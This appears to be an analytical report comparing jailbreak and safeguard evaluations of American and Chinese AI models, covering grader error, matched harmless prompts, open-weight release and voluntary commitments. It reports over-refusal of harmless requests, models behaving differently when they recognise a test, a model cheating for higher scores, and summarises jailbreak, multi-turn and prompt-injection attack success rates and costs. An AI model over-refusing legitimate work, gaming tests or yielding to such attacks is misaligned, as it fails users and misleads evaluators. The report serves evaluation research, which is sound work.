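With *s* at 95% and *f* at 5%, a true gap of 80 points appears as 72. Some graders are far less accurate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that their yes/no jailbreak grader flagged 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless prompts. If *f* were 65%, with *s* still at 95%, an 80-point gap between two countries' models would appear as 24.

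A grader can exaggerate the gap only by making different errors for different developers' models. This could happen with thinking traces, the working text that many models write before a final answer. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from Superagent.sh, found that Opus 4.8 did better than all three open-weight models, and gives the content exposed in thinking traces as one reason. If a trace contains harmful detail but the final answer is a refusal, a tester who reads both will record a failure. A developer can avoid such failures by hiding the trace, without improving its refusal training. Harmful detail still leaks to anyone who can read the trace, so it makes sense to score traces and final answers separately.

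### Credit for refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. To measure how misleading this can be, Zhang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes, first in plain text and then in a disguised format that jailbreak testers use. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

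| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Judged only on disguised harmful requests, Meta's Llama is the safest of the four models and Alibaba's Qwen is tied for last. But Llama refused harmless requests just as often, so its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful. Qwen was the best at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. These are small models, and the results depend on the disguise. With a second kind of disguise, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

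CAISI does not describe a matched set of harmless requests in its cyber or biology safeguard tests, so some of the American models' lead may come from refusing people who had good reasons to ask. *CyberDualEval* separately scores how useful a model is to defenders (safe utility) and how dangerous it is in attackers' hands (threat). In one setting, its three open-weight models scored highest on both, with 61.9% to 68.2% for safe utility and 59.3% to 63.6% for threat. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 complied least often with legitimate requests, although its skill made up for much of that.

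The extra refusals may be justified, because a developer might reasonably accept many refusals of harmless requests to prevent one harmful answer that could lead to mass deaths. But researchers can't distinguish a careful developer from one whose model refuses indiscriminately unless the test includes harmless requests.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Test prompts can be unnaturally blunt, and some resemble published questions that were probably in the model's training data. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the prompts as tests and complies with 5% of those, but complies with 50% of the rest. Its measured compliance rate is 23%, while its rate in ordinary use would be closer to 50%. A second model that never recognises a test and always complies at a rate of 30% would look less safe than the first when tested,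 even though it would be safer in ordinary use.

GLM-5.2's results could partly reflect the model responding to signs of a test, because a request with a stated criminal purpose looks more like a safety test than a technical task does. CAISI supposes that the model was responding to the stated malice. The refusal rates fit both explanations, and CAISI reports no measurement that would separate them.

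Testers could rewrite the same requests to resemble real messages and see whether compliance rises. They could also search the thinking traces for remarks about being tested. Searching traces works better on open-weight models, because whoever runs them can read the full traces. Testers who relied on this method might find more test recognition in Chinese models simply because they could read more of those models' reasoning.

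### A ranking from a Chinese-led team

If American assumptions about what to refuse had produced CAISI's gap, a Chinese team with its own tests might rank the models differently. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial check. Fudan University in Shanghai led the work, with co-authors in Australia and the United States. The text-only tests compared three American models with two Chinese ones, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's closed Doubao 1.8. Higher numbers in this table mean safer models.

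| Model | Five standard benchmarks, average | Safe responses under attack | Refusals under attack | Requests that withstood all 30 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% | 59.7% | 2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% | 66.7% | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first on every measure, but the order of the other models depended on the test. xAI's Grok finished well behind both Chinese models on the standard benchmarks, but all three American models did better than both Chinese ones under 30 kinds of jailbreak. If the country labels were assigned at random, the chance of such a clean split would be 1 in 10, the same as for CAISI's biology test.

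This supports CAISI's finding that Chinese models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks, and comes from a team with no obvious reason to favour American companies. But the gap is much smaller than in CAISI's 2025 test. Under attack, an average of 47% of the American models' responses were safe, compared with 32% of the Chinese models', a difference of 15 percentage points. The two tests used different models and attacks, so their gaps don't measure the same quantity.

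The gap also depends on how responses are scored. GPT-5.2's lead over Doubao under attack is 42 points if we count refusals, 23 if we count safe responses, and 6 if we count only the requests for which every attack failed. The refusal rates are higher than the safe rates because a model can begin with a refusal and then give harmful content. According to the team's own grader, GPT-5.2 did this in more than a quarter of its responses.

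One of the five standard benchmarks is a quiz on social bias, not a test of harmful requests, and Qwen3-VL got only 45% on it. Averaging the other four moves Qwen3-VL from fourth place to second, with 89.0% against GPT-5.2's 90.0%. The quiz may also have been unfair to Qwen3-VL, because Ma and colleagues used another Qwen model to remove easy questions, which probably left those that Qwen models tend to get wrong. On the other hand, a Qwen safety model graded most of the answers in the other four benchmarks, and it may be more lenient towards another Qwen model.

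The team also tested whether models follow rules drawn from NIST's risk framework, the EU's AI Act and Singapore's guidelines for financial firms. GPT-5.2 scored 90%, Qwen3-VL 77%, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 74%, Doubao 65% and Grok 46%. Doubao is one of the few closed Chinese models in any of these comparisons. It did no better than the open-weight Qwen3-VL under attack, and it did worse on these rules. A comparison of one model of each kind is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that keeping a model closed is enough to make it safe.

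Prompt language can change the measured gap more than any of these factors. Under one attack, 97% of Grok's responses were safe in English and 3% in Chinese, so a test only in English would have made the model look nearly immune. On a benchmark written in Chinese, GPT-5.2 and Doubao tied at 79%, Qwen3-VL scored 77% and Gemini scored 74%, so the Chinese developers had no large advantage in their own language.

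The multilingual section of the Fudan-led report is weaker evidence about safeguards than its title suggests, because the models judged whether other texts were safe, in up to 18 languages, and were not asked for harmful help. The summary also gives Grok a multilingual score of 45.97%, the same as its score for following regulations. Grok's detailed multilingual results average about 62%, which would move it from last place to fourth.

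### The configuration a fair comparison needs

To separate the effects of training from those of hosting, a tester should run every model both without filters and behind the same filter. The results without filters would show differences in refusal training, and how much each model's results change with the filter would show what the filter adds. Suitable filters exist outside the big American companies. Mistral, a French developer, has released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules in plain language, according to The Next Web. Also testing each model through its developer's own service would show what customers get.

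The test should include openly malicious requests and requests for the same technical tasks with no stated purpose, each paired with a harmless request on the same theme. Testers from both countries should help write the requests, in English and Chinese, and some should read like messages from real users. Testers should make the same number of attempts on every model, and should choose attacks using one set of requests and score them on another, as CAISI did for hijacking.

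*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that developers can control some differences in test set-up. Beam's developer compared it with 12 open models on biological weapons risk, using each model's recommended settings, the same output limit and three attempts at every task. On several tests, it scored refusals separately from correct answers. Some tests used a jury of three AI graders, from Moonshot AI, Z.ai and OpenAI. A mixed jury is less likely to favour one country's style of answer, although all three graders were also among the models being compared. Human experts who don't know which model wrote an answer should still check a sample, because three AI graders can make the same mistake.

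Unfiltered access to closed models is the hardest part to arrange because only their developers can grant it. CAISI has had such access, but most outside testers haven't. Those testers can still compare open-weight models with one another, because anyone can run them on the same machine without a filter.

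## Open-weight models compared with one another

If DeepSeek's models complied so much more often than OpenAI's and Anthropic's only because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the gap should disappear when every model compared has public weights. If something about Chinese developers causes the gap, their models should still comply more often than American open-weight ones.

### Eight models in one test

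The most useful test of open-weight models comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared eight open-weight models, four American and four Chinese. From the chat models offered by one hosting company, Together AI, the team took those with the most downloads in the previous month, with at most one model per developer in each of two size classes. This gave ten models, but two dropped out when Together AI changed its catalogue. The procedure ignored nationality and safety record, so the team had little room to pick models that suited a conclusion. That is reassuring because one author works at Google DeepMind and two of the eight models are Google's.

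The team sent each model 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories ranging from violent crime to defamation. It then disguised the same requests with published jailbreaks and sent them again. There were twelve jailbreaks, but the results cover only eleven because the AI grader had a problem with one of them. The main measure is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe responses to plain requests − share of safe responses under attack.

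A model that responds safely to 95% of plain requests and 80% of disguised ones has a resilience gap of 15 points. A negative gap means the model gave fewer unsafe responses to disguised requests than to plain ones.

Across all eight models, the rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an average resilience gap of 7.57 points. Results varied a lot between models. In the table, "large" means more than 31 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights).

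| Model | Developer | Country | Size | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | China | Large | Negative |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | China | Large | Negative |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | China | Large | Not negative |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | US | Large | Negative |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | US | Large | 3.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | China | Small | About 21 points (average of the three small models) |
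| Gemma 3N E4B | Google | US | Small | As above |
| LFM2-24B-A2B | Liquid AI | US | Small | As above |

Among the large models, the results don't divide by country. Refusals in DeepSeek's and Moonshot AI's models weakened less under attack than those in OpenAI's gpt-oss, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese developers consistently trained refusals that were easier to break. A clean split between the panel's three American and four Chinese developers would have had a 1 in 35 chance of arising at random, but none appeared. Seven developers are too few to rule out a moderate country effect.

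Size seems to matter more. The averages imply that the five large models had a mean resilience gap of about −0.5 points:

(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5.

The jailbreaks did almost all their damage to the three small models, so averaging by country could mislead. Suppose country made no difference, and every small model had a resilience gap of 21 points and every large one −0.5. The American average would still be 10.3 points and the Chinese average 4.9, because two of the four American models are small and only one of the four Chinese models is. Maple and colleagues call the size finding preliminary because it depends on three small models. It also depends on where they drew the line between small and large. Gemma 4 31B is just over that line, and counting it as small would lower the small models' average to below 16 points.

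The team's attack setup may have put the Chinese models at a disadvantage. The team chose the settings that worked best on three trial models, two of which were Chinese (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 7B). Qwen was also one of the eight models tested, and it had helped to generate one of the attacks. Maple and colleagues found the overlap afterwards and calculated how much it could affect the results. For example, if 30% of Qwen's responses under attack were unsafe, leaving out that attack would lower the rate by at most 7 percentage points. DeepSeek's newer model did well even though the team had tuned the attacks partly on its predecessor.

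### What a negative resilience gap can mean

The resilience gap measures a change, so a model with a small gap can still be unsafe. Suppose model A gives unsafe responses to 2% of plain requests and 8% of disguised ones, while model B goes from 30% to 28%. Model B has the better resilience gap, −2 points against 6, but it gives unsafe responses to disguised requests more than three times as often. The table above shows only how much jailbreaks weakened each model, so readers can't tell from it which country's open models are safer.

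Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative numbers and say that their results don't distinguish between them. A model may have replied harmlessly because it didn't understand a disguised request. The grader may not have understood a disguised answer. Or the model may have recognised the jailbreak and refused it.

Recognising jailbreaks is a real defence, but it can also cause needless refusals. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmless requests once they were put in a disguised format. The MLCommons test has no harmless requests, so a model that refused anything resembling a jailbreak would score very well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index for 56 models. The index handles this problem better because it gives credit for answering harmless requests on the same themes as the harmful ones.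 It also ranks open-weight models separately, after running them all locally without filters, so the models in that ranking don't differ in release type or hosting.

The MLCommons grader's errors also cast doubt on the results. On a sample with human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If they did, perfectly safe models would appear to give unsafe responses 37.9% of the time, double the rate the team measured under attack. The labelled sample probably contained harder cases than the benchmark as a whole, where many responses are plain refusals. We therefore can't correct the published rates with a simple formula. Maple and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise and warn that the grader's errors may differ from model to model.

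Chance also affects the smaller differences. For a model with an average unsafe rate of 11% on the 264 plain requests, the standard error of that rate alone is about 2 points, so the 3.3-point difference for gpt-oss is hard to tell from zero.

### Why DeepSeek-V4-Pro could pass one test and fail another

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study for the safety research organisation FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request but failed 98% to 100% of the time under attack. By the MLCommons formula, that is a resilience gap of 98 to 100 points, whereas MLCommons's own result for the model was negative.

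Both results can be right. The MLCommons figure is an average over eleven attacks, which the team chose to represent the published methods. FAR.AI reported how well a few attacks worked on this particular model. Suppose ten attacks each get unsafe responses 5% of the time and one gets them every time. The average is

(10 × 5% + 100%) / 11 ≈ 13.6%.

If the model also gives unsafe responses to 15% of plain requests, its resilience gap is −1.4 points, even though an attacker who knows the right jailbreak always succeeds. The MLCommons results vary a lot by attack. The two most effective kinds of attack produced unsafe responses 35.7% and 32.8% of the time, averaged over the eight models, while several others did so 12% to 15% of the time.

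The requests also differed. FAR.AI's concerned weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and models usually refuse such requests when they are made plainly. The MLCommons set includes subjects on which models often comply without a jailbreak, which leaves less room for an attack to increase the rate of unsafe responses. Under attack, that rate rose from 3.65% to 17.85% for indiscriminate weapons and from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime, but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. A model's average over all eleven categories can hide a serious weakness in one of them.

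FAR.AI's result is the better guide to what a determined attacker could get from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But it covers one model, and it would help show whether a developer's country affects its safeguards only if someone attacked American models such as gpt-oss or Gemma with the same effort. If those models also failed almost every time, DeepSeek's failure would look like a common weakness of current refusal training.

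The MLCommons attacks were also limited to single messages. Cisco tested 15 closed models with both single messages and longer conversations, and found that rankings can change between the two. Attack success rates differed by more than 15 points for eight of the models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 18% of the time with one message and 73% in a conversation, while some models resisted attacks better in conversation. If open-weight models vary as much, a test with conversations could rank the eight MLCommons models differently.

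### American open-weight models in other tests

NIST gives an average compliance rate of 8% for the four American models in CAISI's 2025 evaluation, which include the open-weight gpt-oss. If the four models count equally, gpt-oss at worst complied with 32% of requests, and only if the other three never complied. If the 5% and 12% that Ticong reports are the rates of the lowest and highest American models, gpt-oss complied with at most 12%.

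Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models from local copies of their weights. This can be true only of the open-weight models, but it suggests that gpt-oss had no more filtering around it than DeepSeek's models did. Even on the reading least favourable to gpt-oss, DeepSeek's most secure model complied 62 points more often than gpt-oss did. Publishing the weights can't explain that difference, because both models are open-weight. The difference could come from refusal training, which could in turn depend on money, company priorities or national rules, since OpenAI and DeepSeek differ in all of these.

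By contrast, Cisco's early 2025 test showed no clear gap between an American open-weight model and a Chinese one. DeepSeek's R1 failed on all 50 prompts, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 48 (96%). If the two models had been equally likely to refuse, the chance that both refusals would come from Llama is about 1 in 4.

Meta is also a very rich American company, so neither nationality nor money guaranteed strong refusals in 2025. OpenAI's and Meta's results came from different tests, with different requests and attacks, so we can't subtract one from the other. Still, the choice of test probably doesn't explain the whole gap between at most 32% and 96%.

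More recent open-weight models from outside China have done badly too. Enkrypt AI (2025), a company that sells AI security products, tested models on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reported attack success rates of 63.1% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 70.4% for Command-A, from the Canadian developer Cohere. These figures come from a press release with at least one inconsistency, since it gives 18.9% as the lowest rate for any model but lists Anthropic's Opus 4 at 14.3%. The figures are good enough to show that both models were far from secure, but I wouldn't rank the two models on a seven-point difference.

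Nvidia's open-weight models are a clearer counterexample to the idea that Chinese ones always have weaker safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes results from a public contest that November in which people tried to break 24 models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking, succeeded against the same model 94.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI.

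Those two rates appear to count a success in any of up to 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 17% for Nvidia's model and 7% for Moonshot AI's. Gray Swan developed 12 of the tracker's tests with Nvidia, so it had no obvious reason to make Nvidia look bad. Three open-weight models also did worse than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in Ubicloud's safety study. One was an older Nvidia model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, and the other two were Chinese.

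These tests cast doubt on a general country effect among open-weight models, and the developer seems to matter more than its country. In 2025, DeepSeek did far worse than OpenAI's open model but about as badly as Meta's, and Moonshot AI later did better than Nvidia on prompt injection.

### Missing filters and removable refusals

Publishing a model's weights weakens its safeguards in two ways. The provider's filters no longer apply, and users can remove the trained-in refusals.

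Prompt-based tests on bare weights measure the effect of missing filters, because the tester runs the model as a private user would. They do not measure the effect of removing the model's refusals at all, as CAISI acknowledges in its GLM-5.2 report.

Suppose a model complies with 4% of harmful requests behind its developer's filter, 40% without the filter, and 95% after someone removes its refusals. Testing the unmodified weights with prompts would show 40% compliance. That result would include the 36-point increase from the missing filter but not the further 55-point increase from removing the refusals.

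Homeland Security Newswire's *Guardrails Under Test*, which describes a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, says that all open-weight models probably share this second weakness, that their refusals can be removed. If so, it can't explain why one open-weight model complies more often than another. But those differences matter less for attackers with some technical skill, who could bring a strict model and a lenient one to roughly the same level. The article calls for developers to test how well refusals resist removal before they publish a model. Such tests might reveal differences between developers that jailbreak tests can't.

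Refusals still matter for everyone who uses the weights unmodified. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said companies hosting an open-weight model want it to behave reasonably by default. A company running a customer service agent does not want to remove the model's refusals and would prefer a model that resists hijacking.

Open release also makes mistakes harder to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the provider of a closed model can apply a fix for all users at once, while the developer of an open one can't ensure that users adopt an update. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it, but copies remain. If testers kept finding new jailbreaks and the closed model's provider kept blocking them, a closed model and an open one with the same score at release could be very different a year later.

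However, a developer that publishes a model's weights can still use filters when it runs the model itself. DeepSeek offers its models through its own service, where it could filter requests and answers as American companies do. Struppek and colleagues ran their tests through that service, and any filters DeepSeek had in place didn't stop the attacks. The near-total failure of DeepSeek-V4-Pro is therefore partly due to how DeepSeek runs its service, and DeepSeek could have done better without withdrawing the weights.

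### Developers with both open and closed models

Comparing open and closed models from the same developer would remove many confounders, because the models share a country, a budget and most of their staff. DeepSeek's nearest equivalent is in the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its "risk control" system, which filters conversations on its own service, and found the model much less safe without it. The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference shows the effect of the filter.

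DeepSeek also compared R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with closed American models. It found the two open models the most vulnerable to jailbreaks and attributed this to the lack of risk control when people host models themselves. That may be right, but both open models were Chinese and all the closed ones were American, so the comparison can't separate the effect of open release from the effect of country. DeepSeek also had a reason to blame hosting rather than its own refusal training.

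OpenAI's models offer a better comparison, since CAISI tested both the open-weight gpt-oss and the closed GPT-5 in 2025. If Ticong's range of 5% to 12% gives the rates for individual models, the two were at most 7 points apart. The refusals of gpt-oss would then have held up nearly as well against public jailbreaks as those of GPT-5, which would be good evidence that open release need not lead to weak refusal training. But the range may describe kinds of request instead of models, and GPT-5 was more capable than gpt-oss. The result also applies only to the unmodified weights of gpt-oss.

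Tests so far have covered Google's open Gemma models and closed Gemini models separately. Maple and colleagues included two Gemma models and no Gemini, while Ma and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro and no Gemma. Running both families on the same requests, with and without the same filter, would be a fairly easy way to learn more about the effect of release strategy. Alibaba's Qwen models could provide a similar comparison for a Chinese developer, now that the company has kept the weights of its latest flagship private.

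## Closed American models compared, and what voluntary commitments explain

In July 2026 FAR.AI published a test of closed models from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI). American state laws on frontier AI don't single out any of the four. The models' results differed more than we would expect if home country or release method determined how well safeguards work.

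### Four models under the same attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on each model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500 by hand. The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose, and the rest were technical questions with little legitimate use.

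Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team screened each attack on 8 requests per domain and then on 24 others, and dropped any that worked on fewer than half. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of a domain's requests.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks |
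|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 (50 to 80) | 385 (366 to 402) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 (11 to 28) | 231 (209 to 253) |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 (0 to 4) | 0 (0 to 4) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 (0 to 4) | 0 (0 to 4) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts with Wilson's formula, the method FAR.AI used. For the random attacks, they show roughly what another 1,000 draws might have produced. They mean less for the expert-guided attacks, because one person chose all 500 and another expert might have chosen better or worse ones. Expert guidance narrowed the gap between the two weaker models. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini under random search but only 1.7 times as many with an expert's help.

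Many of the successful attacks share components, so Grok's total of 448 doesn't mean that it has 448 separate flaws.

The companies' previous models had similar results. Neither Opus 4.8 nor GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak in any domain, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's lead doesn't depend on a single release. The expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

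FAR.AI also reported the cost of finding universal jailbreaks by random search. Averaged over the whole search, each one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who wants only one jailbreak, but has to check that it works reliably, would pay more, an estimated $102 to $206 on Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini. For Claude and GPT, finding a universal jailbreak this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,200.

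The headline of FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), refers to the gap between $58 and $14,200, a factor of about 245. For Gemini the factor is about 51. The accompanying announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. That goes further than the technical report, which counts no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

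### Reasons to doubt the counts

Three automated graders, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, had to agree before a response counted as a success. When people checked 600 responses, they found that the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures and missed 23.6% of the real successes. Errors like these make weak models look safer than they are. If the graders missed the same share of every attack's successes, then

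measured success = 0.764 × true success + 0.023 × (1 − true success),

and an attack would have to work about 98% of the time to score 75%.

In biology, the graders missed a third of the real successes. At that rate, even a perfect attack would score about 67%, too low to count as universal. The real miss rate for strong attacks must be lower, since ten biology attacks on Grok 4.3 did count as universal. The checkers also drew most of their sample evenly from recorded successes and recorded failures, which probably exaggerates the miss rate for strong attacks. Still, a lack of universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than the lack of them for Claude and GPT in other domains.

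An OpenAI grader might also score OpenAI's own models too leniently. The human check gives some reassurance. It included 200 responses from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, and the reviewers found no successful jailbreaks among them after a second look.

A more serious limit is that FAR.AI fixed all its attacks in advance and left out methods that adapt to a model's replies. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards, while FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours for an open-weight model. So experts can break the two strongest models, though these 1,500 attacks did not.

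Cisco's test of 15 closed models did use conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals, and it ranked the developers in a similar order to FAR.AI's test. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports attack success rates of 11% to 16% for Anthropic's models, nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 88% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The two tests used different attacks and model versions, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, switching on Grok's reasoning mode cut its rate by more than 40 percentage points, so one setting on one product can matter as much as the choice of company. Differences in settings don't explain FAR.AI's result, because it ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels and screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level, which should have made them easier to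 break.

AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the US government restricted Fable 5 in June over a cyber jailbreak and lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic fixed the problem. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later. The fix might explain some of Fable 5's resistance to cyber jailbreaks, but Opus 4.8 withstood the same attacks.

FAR.AI also did not measure how much these safeguards hinder legitimate users. Fable 5's service blocked all 360 harmful requests before the model wrote anything, and a filter this strict probably blocks harmless requests too. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, it classified the question as biology and moved him to a different model.

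FAR.AI has some financial connection to the companies it ranked. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the AI Safety Fund as a main supporter. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, backs that fund. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes another connection: FAR.AI had given Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the results of an earlier test on harmful persuasion, and newer models from all three then did better on it. Neither connection explains the ranking well, because Google has both and still came third of four.

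Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This is a fair criticism of a test that doesn't check whether the harmful answers are accurate, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks worked so often on Gemini and never on Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

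### What the four companies did differently

The companies seem to agree about which requests a model should refuse. Large differences between their models appeared only under jailbreak attacks. FAR.AI also sent each of 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 each, and Claude to none. When FAR.AI asked the models to classify the requests, they labelled nearly all of them as harmful or blocked them.

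Some of the companies' choices are visible in which requests their services blocked before the model began to answer. This table combines both kinds of request, again without jailbreaks.

| Share blocked before the model answered | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyber | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
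| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Defences other than blocking at this stage can also work. OpenAI blocked hardly any chemical requests this way, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry. The model's refusal training or later checks must have prevented one.

Google's column is the most useful for working out causes, because Google blocked 99% of the biology requests and none of the cyber requests. Its country, legal position, staff and wealth are the same in both rows, so none of these can explain the difference. Google evidently knows how to build a filter but had not applied one to cyber requests.

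Gleave's experience of reporting flaws also suggests that priorities matter. He says one developer will respond to a report of a severe universal jailbreak by saying it isn't on the roadmap, while another will treat the same kind of finding as an emergency. Google does very well on some other threats. iAfrica reports that two of its Gemini 4 models were the hardest to compromise by prompt injection in Gray Swan's tracker of December 2026, with compromise rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. But on a test of whether models cheat to get a better score, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's best model.

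Differences among American companies can exceed those between countries. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security vendor, scores American and Chinese models on one scale, where a higher score means better security. In July, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 and Grok 4.3 scored 16.25, a gap of 77 points between two closed American models. The Chinese open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, 30 points above Grok 4.3. In August, F5 Labs put Fable 5 at the top of its table and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which matches FAR.AI's order.

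xAI did not stay there. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third with 93.31, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max is sixth with 92.31. The scoring may have changed between editions, so the rise of 77 points from Grok 4.3 isn't a reliable measure of improvement. But third place suggests that a company can strengthen its safeguards a great deal within months, while its nationality stays the same.

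### Signatures and results

Developers' choices might follow from their promises. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's list of signatories includes all four companies that FAR.AI later tested, as well as France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. The signatories promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for unacceptable risk and explain how they would stay below them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that they also said they would not develop or deploy a system if they couldn't reduce its risks enough.

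More organisations joined later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By March 2025 it included Nvidia and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI as signatories, but not DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

The table below compares signatures on voluntary commitments and published safety frameworks with test results. The results come from different tests, so only large differences within the same test mean much.

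| Developer | Signed at Seoul or soon after | Safety framework by March 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No universal jailbreaks (FAR.AI) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No universal jailbreaks (FAR.AI) |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 249 universal jailbreaks (FAR.AI) |
| xAI | Yes | Draft | 448 universal jailbreaks (FAR.AI) |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | Fewest biology answers of three Chinese models (CAISI) |
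| DeepSeek | No | None listed | More biology answers than Z.ai (CAISI) |
| Moonshot AI | No | None listed | More biology answers than Z.ai (CAISI) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Over 90% attack success in conversations (Cisco) |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | Easiest of 24 models to break (Gray Swan) |

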